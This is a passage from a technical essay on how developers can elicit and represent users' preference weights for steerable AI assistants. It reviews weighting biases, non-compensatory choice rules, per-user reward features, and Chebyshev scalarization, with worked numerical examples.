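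People may ignore the range they are shown because they already have another one in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested this explanation in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?* after finding that people barely adjusted their weights to the range. Six experiments by Beattie and Baron, which Monat summarises, support it. Five showed no sensitivity to range, and the sixth used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. Most users have read enough long and short answers to already have a range for brevity in mind, so showing them a new one may have little effect.

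### Swing and trade-off questions

Both methods that did better in Fischer's experiments make people compare specific improvements. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) describe the steps in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*.

In swing weighting, the user first imagines the worst possible answer, which here has 1,000 words and none of the ten facts. They can raise one quality to its best level and choose to include all ten facts. This improvement gets 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points cutting the answer to 100 words would be worth by comparison, and the user says 60. Dividing each score by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625 for facts and 0.375 for length.

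A trade-off question needs no importance points. The analyst describes an answer with all ten facts in 1,000 words, and asks how many facts a 100-word answer would need to be equally good. If the user says four, then

*w*₁ × 1 + *w*₂ × 0 = *w*₁ × 0.4 + *w*₂ × 1,

where *w*₁ is the weight on thoroughness and *w*₂ the weight on brevity. So *w*₂ is 0.6 times *w*₁, which gives the same weights as before. But the 0.4 assumes that each fact adds the same value. If the four most useful facts provide 70% of the value of all ten, the same reply makes *w*₂ only 0.3 times *w*₁ and raises the thoroughness weight to 0.77. Analysts therefore need to know how value rises with each quality before they can use the reply.

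Trade-off questions are also hard to answer. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants, most of them students, asked for examples of how to answer them. Of 373 people, 35 gave at least one reply implying that a quality they had chosen themselves was worth nothing. Another 36 were perfectly consistent, but only because they treated all qualities as equally important. Inconsistency grew with the number of qualities. Comparing every pair takes one question for two qualities but ten for five, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wants a shorter answer.

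Monat prefers to keep simple importance weights and fix the scale instead. Each person names an excellent level and a terrible one from experience, and these set the ends of the scale whatever options are available. In a test with 42 students and staff at a technical university, 67% preferred this kind of weighting and 21% preferred swing weighting. Swing weights led 14% to rank a slightly cheaper car above one that performed equally well and was a little better on fuel economy and style, while the fixed scale led nobody to do so. Monat counts this ranking as an error, but a buyer could reasonably prefer saving $100 to getting one extra mile per gallon and a slightly better style score. The test is therefore stronger evidence that people find the fixed scale easier, and weaker evidence that it gives them the right weights.

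### Splitting a quality in two

How finely a list divides an objective into qualities also affects the objective's weight. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives that were divided into three, four, five or six qualities. The more finely divided objectives received significantly more weight. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived weights from judgements of whole options.

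Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain this as a failure to move far enough from equal weights. Employees of an electric utility weighted economic and environmental effects of plans to expand the power system. They did so twice, once with all the effects in a single list and once group by group. The results fitted the explanation. A simplified version of the model is

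stated weight = (1 − *a*)/*n* + *a* × true weight,

where *n* is the number of qualities and *a* says how far people move from equal weights.

Suppose a user's true weights are 0.6 for thoroughness and 0.4 for brevity, and *a* is 0.5. With two sliders, they set thoroughness to 0.55. If the developer splits thoroughness into detail and coverage, each with a true weight of 0.3, the user sets each to about 0.32. Thoroughness now gets 0.63 in total, so the user will receive longer answers even though their preferences haven't changed.

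The same model lets a developer correct the bias. The two totals for thoroughness, 0.55 and 0.63, differ by (1 − *a*)/6, which gives *a* = 0.5. Putting that into the formula recovers the true weight of 0.6. The user has to answer twice, and the correction works only if they move equally far from equal weights both times.

*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, 2001) found that splitting a quality can also reduce its total weight. Pöyhönen's explanation is that people choose numbers that mostly express an order. A standard formula for turning ranks into weights shows how this could happen. It gives 0.75 and 0.25 for two qualities, and 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for three. The user with true weights of 0.6 for thoroughness and 0.4 for brevity ranks thoroughness first, so thoroughness gets 0.75. After thoroughness is split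 into detail and coverage, at 0.3 each, brevity ranks first and the combined weight of detail and coverage falls to 0.39. For a user with true weights of 0.7 and 0.3, both halves still rank above brevity, and their combined weight rises to 0.89.

Group averages can hide differences between individuals' weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that averages tend towards equal weights and don't describe individuals. If half of an assistant's users want a thoroughness weight of 0.8 and half want 0.2, the average is 0.5, which suits none of them.

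### Different questions, different weights

In their 1997 experiment, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had 407 people compare three jobs or careers they were considering, on two to five criteria of their own choosing. Each person weighted the criteria with five methods: direct, swing, trade-off, SMART and the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). SMART starts by giving the least important criterion 10 points. In AHP, people compare criteria in pairs using phrases such as "strongly more important". The table gives the average ratio between the weights of the two most important criteria, across four groups of participants. The last column shows what the thoroughness weight would be if a user weighting two qualities gave that ratio.

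| Method | Average ratio | Equivalent weight on thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.31–1.62 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Swing | 1.23–1.45 | 0.55–0.59 |
| Trade-off | 1.36–1.56 | 0.58–0.61 |
| SMART | 1.46–1.83 | 0.59–0.65 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.17–2.44 | 0.68–0.71 |
| AHP, standard scale | 3.76–3.93 | 0.79–0.80 |

The two AHP scales attach different numbers to the same phrases. "Strongly more important" means a ratio of 5 on the standard scale and 2.33 on the balanced one, but people used the phrase about equally often with both. Much of the difference in weights therefore comes from the scale rather than the people. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of participants, so for the other 31%, the recommended job depended on the method.

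Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that practitioners can use whichever method they like, as long as they check it against another. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, advise against direct questions about importance, such as asking people to divide 100 points. The 1997 experiment doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it never changed the ranges and couldn't show whether direct weights respond to them. Fischer's experiments did test this, and the direct weights did badly.

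Swing weighting also has a weakness, which is that people tend to give the qualities similar weights. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) reports a test of five weighting methods on 146 students who were choosing a means of public transport. Swing weighting, SMART and dividing points produced more equal weights than AHP and the best–worst method, which compares every quality with the most and least important ones. Weighting qualities in groups reduced the tendency in all five methods. But more unequal weights aren't necessarily more accurate, since AHP's standard scale itself makes weights more unequal.

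Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend ranking the qualities before giving them numbers, weighting them in groups, and avoiding lists that describe one objective in much more detail than the others. They report that most analysts use swing weights and check them with a few trade-off questions. No method they discuss removes the biases completely, and they say people partly construct their preferences while weighting.

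### Setting up sliders for an assistant

A typical slider panel resembles the direct questions that did worst in Fischer's experiments. It names each quality and leaves the user to decide what the ends of the scale mean. People can differ widely about that. The price Monat's participants considered terrible for an ordinary family car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. Suppose two buyers agree that $18,000 is excellent and both give price a weight of 0.5, but the first considers $22,000 terrible and the second $60,000. An extra $1,000 then lowers the car's value to the first buyer by more than ten times as much as it does for the second.

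A developer can avoid this by labelling the slider with an exchange rate. In the example with facts and words, a thoroughness weight of 0.5 means that one more fact justifies up to 90 extra words. At 0.625 the limit is 150 words, and at 0.8 it is 360. These limits stay the same when the options for the next prompt cover a narrower range, whereas the limits implied by weights on a rescaled score change. The developer would first have to measure how many points the reward model gives for a fact and for a saved word, and those amounts may vary between prompts.

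The choice of unit also matters. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people give too much weight to proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Word count is a proxy for reading time, so a label such as "up to 40 seconds of extra reading" may work better than a number of words.

The number people start from can affect the weights they state. Pöyhönen gives the example of someone who weights four qualities. If they start by giving the least important quality 10, they might give the four 10, 20, 40 and 70. If they start by giving the most important quality 100, they might give the same four 70, 80, 90 and 100. The top quality gets half of the total weight in the first case and 29% in the second. A slider's default is also a starting number. If users move only halfway from the default to the weight they want, someone who wants 0.8 will stop at 0.65 when the default is 0.5,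 and at 0.5 when the default is 0.2.

Some users will leave the default alone, perhaps because they take it as a recommendation. *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, 2026) reports experiments in which a preference for the status quo affected people's weights, but working through a structured procedure greatly reduced its effect on the final decision. A slider panel has no such procedure, but a developer could ask new users one trade-off question and set the default from their answer.

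Round numbers are a problem on steep sliders. In the 1997 experiment, 62% of people used only multiples of ten for swing weighting. With two qualities, the closest they can get to equal weights, other than equal weights themselves, is 100 against 90, or a weight of 0.526. In the example of the model that can give only an essay or a single line, suppose the reference model gives each half the probability. Moving from equal weights to 0.526 raises the share of essays from 50% to 63% when the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1, but to more than 99% when it has a strength of 0.01. With the weaker penalty, users who think in tens can't ask for a share between 50% and 99%.

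### Do stated weights match the answers people choose?

Very little direct evidence shows whether users of assistants can state their own weights. Hardly any research from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask users for numerical weights and then compare them with the answers the same users choose. The older experiments suggest that stated weights and choices are likely to differ, but they don't show how large the difference would be for someone who reads answers every day and sees the effect of each setting.

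A developer could check a user's stated weights with pairs of real answers. The user who gave weights of 0.625 and 0.375 should accept up to 450 extra words for three more facts. The developer shows them two pairs in which the longer answer has three more facts. It has 300 more words in the first pair and 600 more in the second. If the stated weights are right, the user picks the longer answer in the first pair and the shorter one in the second. If they pick the longer answer both times, a fact is worth at least 200 words to them, and their thoroughness weight should be at least 0.69. Several pairs around each limit would show whether this was a slip, and the developer could set aside further pairs to test whether the stated or the revised weights better predict new choices.

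Weights inferred from choices have biases too. Market researchers often infer weights from people's preferences between whole products, a method called conjoint analysis. *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels in Conjoint Results* (Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein, 1990) reports that a quality seems more important when the products show more intermediate levels of it, even if the range stays the same. A developer who shows answers of 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 words but only two levels of thoroughness may therefore overestimate how much users care about length.

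Even after a careful comparison, the weights people state may disagree with the choices they make. A student might set a slider high for thoroughness because they want to learn the subject, then choose the short answer every evening because they are tired. Those choices would predict the next evening's choice better than the slider would, but the student may still want the assistant to follow the slider.

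## Do people choose by rules that no weighted sum can express?

People sometimes refuse to give up any of one quality for more of another. Someone with a nut allergy won't accept a recipe with nuts, however quick and cheap it is. Psychologists call this a non-compensatory rule, because a high score on one quality cannot make up for a low score on another. Swing weights and trade-off questions don't account for such rules, because they rest on the assumption that people will trade one quality for another and only need help with the numbers.

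### Four rules that allow no exchange

Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, review how shoppers narrow down a long list of products. They define six such rules, including these four:

- **Conjunctive.** The person accepts an option only if every quality reaches a minimum. A reader who needs at least 0.3 on both thoroughness and brevity accepts the paragraph B and rejects the essay A and the single line C.
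- **Disjunctive.** One sufficiently high quality is enough. A car buyer might consider every hybrid and every sporty sedan, whatever their other features.
- **Lexicographic.** The person ranks options by the most important quality and uses the next one only to break ties. Someone in a hurry might take the shortest answer and compare thoroughness only between answers of equal length.
- **Elimination by aspects.** The person drops every option that lacks one important feature, then turns to another feature, until one option is left. The reference entry *Elimination by aspects* describes a traveller who drops hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by distance from the beach and by guest reviews.

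In Tversky's original 1972 version of elimination by aspects, the person picks each feature at random, and more important features are more likely to be picked. This matters when two options are alike. Suppose thoroughness and brevity are equally important to a user who sees A, a reworded copy of A, and C. Half the time the user starts with brevity and takes C, and otherwise they start with thoroughness and take A or its copy. C therefore wins half the time, just as it would against A alone. In the usual noisy version of a weighted sum, an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total, so three options with equal totals would each win a third of the time.

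### What a weighted sum can copy

Weighted sums can copy a lexicographic order if the qualities have few levels. Suppose a user cares first about whether an answer is correct, then whether it cites sources, then whether it is short, and each is yes or no. Weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 reproduce this order exactly, because a correct answer gets 4/7 and the other two qualities together add only 3/7. Hauser and colleagues give the general pattern, in which each weight is twice the next.

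Finer scales need steeper weights. If thoroughness comes first and its scores differ by at least δ, while brevity ranges from 0 to 1, the weight on thoroughness must satisfy

*w*δ > 1 − *w*, or *w* > 1/(1 + δ).

That weight is 0.91 when δ is 0.1 and 0.99 when δ is 0.01. At such weights, the scorer's mistakes matter a great deal. With *w* at 0.99, an error of just over 0.01 in the thoroughness score changes the total more than moving from the lowest brevity score to the highest.

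If a user ranks answers by thoroughness and uses a second score only to break ties, and both scores can take any value between 0 and 1, then no weights can reproduce the ranking. Debreu showed in 1954 that no other real-valued utility function can either. If some utility function *u* did, then for every thoroughness level *t*, the answer (*t*, 1) would beat (*t*, 0), leaving a gap between *u*(*t*, 0) and *u*(*t*, 1). The gaps for different levels couldn't overlap, because a more thorough answer always beats a less thorough one. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so every level would need a different fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so *u* can't exist.

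A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, and any consistent ranking of a finite list can be represented by a utility function. The practical problem for a developer is therefore how steep the weights must be, rather than Debreu's result.

The third user, who ranks answers by the lower of the two scores, prefers B to both A and C. No weights produce that ranking, because B is an unsupported point. A weighted sum also can't reproduce a conjunctive rule that accepts only B. If a developer accepts every answer whose weighted sum passes some cut-off, a cut-off low enough to admit B also admits A or C.

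Recoding the scores can remove this obstacle. If each answer gets 1 for a quality that reaches 0.3 and 0 for one that doesn't, A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (1, 1) and C becomes (0, 1), and equal weights select B. But yes-or-no features aren't always enough. Hauser and colleagues describe a buyer who considers a hybrid if it seats five, or a sporty sedan if it handles well. Suppose this buyer accepts a hybrid that seats five but handles badly and a sporty sedan that handles well but seats four, and rejects a hybrid that handles well but seats four and a sporty sedan that seats five but handles badly. The two accepted cars have the same features between them as the two rejected ones, so both pairs have the same combined score under any weights. No weights can therefore put both accepted cars above a cut-off and both rejected cars below it.

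No utility function can represent some patterns of choice. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) showed that under certain experimental conditions people's choices form predictable cycles. Suppose a user picks the more thorough of two answers unless their thoroughness scores are within 0.1 of each other, in which case they pick the briefer one. With scores written as (thoroughness, brevity), they prefer (0.5, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.2), and B, at (0.4, 0.4), to (0.5, 0.3), but they prefer (0.6, 0.2) to B. A weighted sum can't produce this cycle, and neither can any other rule that ranks answers by giving each one a single number.

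### How often people use such rules

Process-tracing studies examine how people reach a decision as well as what they choose. Researchers hide information about the options behind cards and record which ones people turn over, or ask people to think aloud. In a 1976 study, Payne had people choose apartments. They searched as if weighing one quality against another when there were two apartments, but eliminated some as quickly as possible when there were six or twelve. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*, which applied both methods to bank loan officers, describes the same tendency in earlier research, most of it on consumers.

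*A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules* (Gilbride and Allenby, 2004) fits a statistical model to people's choices. The model assumes that people first screen out some options and then choose among the rest by a weighted sum with some noise. The screening rule can itself be compensatory, so the model doesn't assume in advance that people screen by non-compensatory rules. The table gives the paper's result for cameras beside others that Hauser and colleagues collected.

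| Product | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Filmed sorting of 100 descriptions | 76% used a simple rule |
| Cars | Process tracing | 86% used a non-compensatory rule |
| Air conditioners | Thinking aloud | 89% screened options |
| Cameras | Fitted model | 92% probably screened by a non-compensatory rule |
| Computers | Fitted model | 58% fitted a lexicographic rule best, 17% tied |
| Smartphones | Fitted model | 56% fitted a lexicographic rule best |

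Many people combine the two kinds of rule. In one mobile phone study, a respondent in Hong Kong wrote that the price should be no more than about $2,000, the camera should have at least one megapixel and the phone must not be pink, but also had milder preferences for a large screen and a sliding design. *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* reports that, on data from a commercial survey, a model in which people screen out some options and weigh up the rest did better than pure elimination by aspects.

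These percentages probably overstate how often users of an assistant would follow such rules. Most of them concern the first stage of shopping, when people face dozens of products. In the filmed car study, 87% of participants spent less than eight seconds on each car. According to Hauser and colleagues, many options, many features and time pressure all favour simple rules, while having few options does not. Someone comparing two drafts at a desk has little need to screen out options, but the reader in the lift has no time and may well judge by length alone.

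The preferences users express also depend on how a developer asks. Hauser and colleagues report that people behave more lexicographically when they choose between options than when they do a matching task, such as saying how much of one quality would make up for another. Setting a slider is closer to matching, so a user could honestly report a moderate weight on brevity and then choose the shortest answer every time.

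### Linear models predict well anyway

Dawes argued in 1979 that weighted sums predict surprisingly well even with crude weights, such as equal weights on standardised scores. Hauser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about product choice. When researchers limited the weights so that no feature counted more than about four times as much as another, non-compensatory models usually predicted better. Without that limit, weighted sums did about as well. Weights that differ greatly can imitate some non-compensatory rules, so a good fit doesn't show that people were weighing one feature against another.

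A good fit also depends on which pairs the researcher tests. Suppose the third user compares two random answers whose scores are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. Equal weights predict their choice five times out of six. But in half of these pairs one answer dominates the other, so any sensible rule predicts the choice correctly. In the remaining pairs, equal weights are right only two times out of three, compared with one in two for a coin toss. They are wrong every time the choice is between B and either extreme. A steerable model is supposed to offer undominated answers, so the pairs in which one answer dominates are no use to its developer as a test.

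A model that predicts most choices can still be wrong about which change people would prefer. In a study of handheld GPS devices that Hauser and colleagues describe, the fitted weight was higher on average for Magellan than for Garmin, which implied that a device would gain customers by switching its brand to Magellan. The non-compensatory model, which predicted new choices better, implied the opposite. Only 12% of people used brand to decide which devices to consider, and 82% of those wanted Garmin.

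### Straight and curved utilities for individuals

The most direct recent test fits a separate utility function to each person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, used four datasets of real choices: who should get a kidney, who should receive donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare (Moral Machine), and which of several language model answers is better (Community Alignment). Their linear model gives the probability of choosing option *a* over *b* as

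σ(Σ θᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)).

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two options' scores on feature *i*, and θᵢ is the person's weight on it. The quadratic model adds γᵢ(*a*ᵢ² − *b*ᵢ²) for each feature, so each extra unit of a feature can be worth more or less than the last.

The extra terms can account for a preference for B. If a score of *x* on either quality is worth 2*x* − *x*², then A and C are each worth 1 and B is worth 1.28. But the extra terms can't fully reproduce the third user's rule, because the value each quality adds doesn't depend on the other's score.

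Wojtowicz and colleagues tested each model on choices that weren't used to fit it. They measured accuracy and log loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower log loss is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.69.

| Dataset | Choices per person | Log loss, linear | Log loss, quadratic | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, quadratic | People the quadratic helped |
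|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 0.285 | 0.263 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 56 of 77 |
| Food donations | 45 | 0.447 | 0.542 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 3 of 19 |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 1.005 | 2.024 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1 of 200 |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 0.512 | 0.544 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 1,079 of 2,387 |

On Community Alignment, the dataset closest to a steerable assistant, the quadratic model helped a little under half of the people. It picked the right answer more often but had a worse log loss, which suggests overconfidence. A wrong prediction made with 99% confidence has a log loss of 4.6, against 1.2 at 70%. A developer who only needs to pick the better of two drafts might still prefer the quadratic model, but training on its fitted utilities would exaggerate the differences between answers, which has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty.

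Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that the linear model is the better estimator on three of the four datasets, but that result reflects the amount of data more than people's preferences. The quadratic model did better on the kidney dataset, the only one with hundreds of choices per person. People contradicted themselves on 6.9% of the kidney questions they answered more than once, which limits any model's accuracy on those questions to 93.1%. The quadratic model reached 92.5% and the linear model 89.9%. On Moral Machine, even the linear model had a worse log loss than a coin toss, so that dataset can hardly show which kind of utility people have.

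Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated that treating quadratic utilities as linear loses 1.1% of total welfare for kidneys and 4.0% for Community Alignment. These figures are for a single policy that serves everyone, so errors about different people can partly cancel, which can't happen with a personalised assistant.

### Can richer features make any utility linear?

Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that their framework requires utility to be linear only in the features the developer chooses. For example, adding the square of a score as a feature lets a weighted sum express a quadratic utility. Taken to its conclusion, this argument seems to solve the third user's problem.

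In the extreme case, every possible outcome has its own feature. Mertens and colleagues describe this for reinforcement learning, where each state the agent can be in has its own feature, and the weight on that feature is the reward for being there. In the running example, the features would be "is A", "is B" and "is C", and weights of (0, 1, 0) select B. With these features, any utility function over finitely many answers is a weighted sum.

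If each answer has its own weight, learning that a user likes answer B doesn't help predict whether they will like an answer that differs from B by one word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, answers of 50 tokens alone would need about 10²³⁵ weights. The claim that utility is linear is useful and testable only if the developer fixes a short list of features beforehand and uses it for many answers.

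Sometimes adding one well-chosen feature lets a weighted sum express the rule. Suppose the developer adds the lower of the thoroughness and brevity scores as a third feature. A becomes (1, 0, 0), B becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and C becomes (0, 1, 0). Any weight above 0.2 on the new feature then selects B, if the user splits the remaining weight equally between thoroughness and brevity. The third user's utility has weights of (0, 0, 1).

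This repair works only for the timescale on which the developer computes the feature. Mertens and colleagues note that features added up step by step can't in general express a nonlinear utility of the totals or of long-run averages. Suppose a student judges a two-answer conversation by the lower of its total scores. An essay followed by a single line totals (1, 1), so the student values it at 1 and prefers it to two copies of B, which are worth 0.8. But the new feature is 0 for both the essay and the single line, and 0.4 for each copy of B, so its sum is higher for the two copies of B. Richer features don't help with Tversky's circles either, as long as each feature describes a single answer.

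### Learned features with personal weights

Several systems from 2025 look for a middle way. They learn a modest number of features from many people's choices and then give each user a linear weight on every feature. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward for user *h* as

*r*ₕ(*y*) = Σ *w*ₕᵢ φᵢ(*y*),

where φᵢ(*y*) is the score of answer *y* on learned feature *i*. A neural network computes the features, so they can be highly nonlinear in the text. During training, the developer fits the features and every rater's weights together, using comparisons labelled by rater. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the developer fits only the weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

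That last step needs little data. With ten comparisons from each new user, the method predicted about 70% of further choices, and with 30 comparisons it adapted well. Networks that used the personal weights nonlinearly did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters for ten examples. But this doesn't show that people's preferences are linear, because the users were simulations that liked or disliked each of 13 simple properties, such as length, and chose by adding up those likes and dislikes.

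Learning the features takes far more data and many raters. Barreto and colleagues derive an error bound that doesn't shrink to zero as each rater contributes more comparisons, unless the number of raters also grows. They also warn that with too many features, the system may in effect learn a separate reward model for each rater, and those features would be of little use for anyone new.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar design on 28 volunteers. It estimated each person's weights from 15 comparisons, and in 15 more the person chose between a standard GPT-4o answer and a personalised one. The personalised answer won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The linear weights were clearly useful, but this experiment did not compare them with a nonlinear model. In another test, with 40 comparisons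 per user, using more than six features improved results little. Adding every square and pairwise product to a model with 15 features would raise the number of weights to estimate from 15 to 135.

Learned weights are also hard to read. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the same choices fit many different pairs of features and weights. Suppose a user's reward is 0.7 × thoroughness + 0.3 × brevity. A system could equally well learn the sum and the difference of the two scores as its features, because

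0.7*t* + 0.3*b* = 0.5(*t* + *b*) + 0.2(*t* − *b*).

The weights are now 0.5 and 0.2, and neither is the weight on thoroughness. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name the main directions in their learned features after reading the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which gave labels such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". *FaST* (2025) describes a design that avoids some of the ambiguity, because each feature has its own frozen reward model and the user's answers to a questionnaire determine only the weights.

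A feature can make a slider harder to interpret even if its name is clear. Suppose a user has weights of 0.3 for thoroughness, 0.3 for brevity and 0.4 for the lower of the two scores. When brevity is lower, another unit of brevity is worth 0.7 and another unit of thoroughness is worth 0.3. When thoroughness is lower, these values swap. Because the rate of trade-off depends on which score is lower, a label such as "one more fact justifies up to 90 extra words" would be right for some answers and wrong for others.

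A developer can check whether an extra feature is worth the added complication by fitting a model to each user's choices with and without it, then comparing the two models' log loss on new choices. Neither answer in these new pairs should dominate the other, because both models would predict well on pairs where one does.

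## Do Chebyshev and concave scoring reach what weights miss?

A developer can serve the third user by adding features to the weighted sum, or by keeping the same thoroughness and brevity scores and changing the rule that combines them. The best-known alternative to a weighted sum is Chebyshev (also spelled Tchebycheff) scalarization, which scores an option by how far it falls short of an ideal point.

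### Scoring by the largest shortfall

The ideal point *z* combines the best level of each quality, usually the highest score any option reaches or slightly more. When the qualities conflict, no option gets there. The Chebyshev score of a reward vector *r* is its largest weighted shortfall,

max over *i* of *w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ),

and lower is better. In the running example the ideal point is (1, 1). At equal weights, the essay A has weighted shortfalls of 0 on thoroughness and 0.5 on brevity, so it scores 0.5, and so does the single line C. The paragraph B falls 0.6 short on both, which gives it 0.3, and B wins. It keeps winning at every thoroughness weight between 0.375 and 0.625.

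With suitable weights, Chebyshev scoring can select any Pareto-optimal point, whatever the shape of the front. If the ideal point is slightly above the best score on every quality, every shortfall is positive, and each weight can be inversely proportional to the chosen point's shortfall on that quality. The chosen point's weighted shortfalls are then all equal. A rival with a lower Chebyshev score would need a smaller shortfall on every quality, so it would be better on all of them, which is impossible if the chosen point is Pareto-optimal.

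Chebyshev scoring can select an intermediate treasure in Deep Sea Treasure, where weighted sums can select only the nearest and furthest ones. It scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, and the lowest score wins. Here the ideal is (124, −1), meaning the largest treasure after one step. The treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps, so it falls short by 74 on treasure and 13 on time. With a weight of 0.15 on treasure and 0.85 on time, it scores about 11. The next best option, the treasure worth 74, scores 13.6.

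On a continuous front, the point with the best Chebyshev score usually has equal weighted shortfalls. With weights of 0.7 for thoroughness and 0.3 for brevity, the brevity shortfall is then two and a third times as large as the thoroughness shortfall. Because these weights are not exchange rates, as they are in a weighted sum, a developer who switches from a weighted sum to a Chebyshev score can't carry over the users' old settings.

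The rule also ignores everything except the largest shortfall. Suppose the model could write a tidier paragraph that scores (0.4, 0.5). It dominates B, but both score 0.3 at equal weights because they have the same largest shortfall, in thoroughness. B is then only weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no option beats it on every quality. A common fix is to add a small multiple of the total shortfall to each score. With a multiple of 0.01, the tidier paragraph scores 0.311 and B scores 0.312, so the tidier paragraph wins because lower is better.

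### Smoothing the maximum

Chebyshev scoring gives a poor gradient for training neural networks because only the quality with the largest weighted shortfall contributes to it. Near a balanced point, a tiny change can give the other quality the larger weighted shortfall, which makes the direction of training jump.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with

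μ log Σ exp(*w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)/μ),

where μ is a positive smoothing parameter. With *m* qualities, the result exceeds the true maximum by at most μ log *m*. Its gradient is a weighted sum of all the qualities' gradients, in which quality *i* has the multiplier

*w*ᵢ × exp(*w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)/μ) / Σ exp(*w*ⱼ(*z*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ)/μ).

Training on the smooth score is therefore like training on a weighted sum whose weights keep shifting towards whichever quality lags. For convex problems, cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps with the smooth score and about a hundred times as many with the unsmoothed version.

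Too much smoothing can make the score miss options that a weighted sum misses. When μ is very large, the multipliers hardly depend on the shortfalls, so the score ranks options like a weighted sum. In the running example at equal weights, B beats A when μ is 0.1 (0.37 against 0.50, where lower is better) but loses when μ is 1 (0.99 against 0.97). When μ is above about 0.61, no weights select B. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every Pareto-optimal point has a weight vector that selects it once μ is small enough, but a developer doesn't know beforehand how small that is.

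They tested the rule on networks that learn several tasks at once, giving every task the same weight. The table shows the average change in performance compared with training a separate network for each task.

| Dataset | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Smooth Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes, 3 tasks | +0.9% | −5.7% | +8.5% |
| Office objects, 3 image sources | −0.6% | −0.7% | +1.5% |
| Molecules, 11 properties | −146% | −252% | −58% |

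The unsmoothed Chebyshev score did worse than a plain weighted sum every time, although in theory it can select more points. Each run produced a single compromise, so these results are weak evidence about sliders. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to sliders, Lin and colleagues trained models to return a solution for any weight vector on 11 design and test problems, and measured how much of the true front's hypervolume was missing. For a rocket injector, the shortfall was 0.142 with weighted sums, 0.027 with the Chebyshev score and 0.011 with the smooth version. The smooth version was best on every problem except a hatch cover, where weighted sums were very slightly ahead.

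### Losses, averages or single answers

Papers on Chebyshev scoring apply the formula to a network's training losses, a policy's average rewards, or the rewards of each answer. A training loss measures a model's errors and may be only a stand-in for what a user wants. Scoring average rewards can lead to a different best policy than scoring each answer's rewards, because the score isn't linear. The table gives the results for the running example at equal weights.

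| Policy | Largest weighted shortfall of the average | Average of each answer's largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fair coin between A and C | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Scoring the average selects the coin, and scoring each answer selects B. The developer faces the same choice here as between SER and ESR.

A KL penalty makes the difference starker. Suppose the developer subtracts the penalty from every average score and then maximises a smooth, concave function of the results that rises with each score. The best policy must also maximise a weighted sum of those results, with weights proportional to the function's slopes at that point, because if another policy had a higher weighted sum, mixing in a little of it would raise the function too. So this kind of training can only produce policies that some weight vector would also produce. With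 a uniform reference model and β at 0.1, weighted sums put a 16% ceiling on B, and the same ceiling applies to every such function of the penalised averages.

Applying the Chebyshev score to each answer removes that limit. The rewards for A, B and C become −0.5, −0.3 and −0.5, and the same training produces a model that writes B 79% of the time.

A developer can also skip the training, sample several drafts for a prompt and show the user the one with the best Chebyshev score. With equal weights, this picks B whenever B is among the drafts, as the third user would.

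### Control along a flat face

If policies may randomise and the score applies to averages, weighted sums already reach the whole front. Qiu and colleagues show what the Chebyshev score adds in that case. They define it with an ideal level slightly above the best achievable average for each objective, and prove two results:

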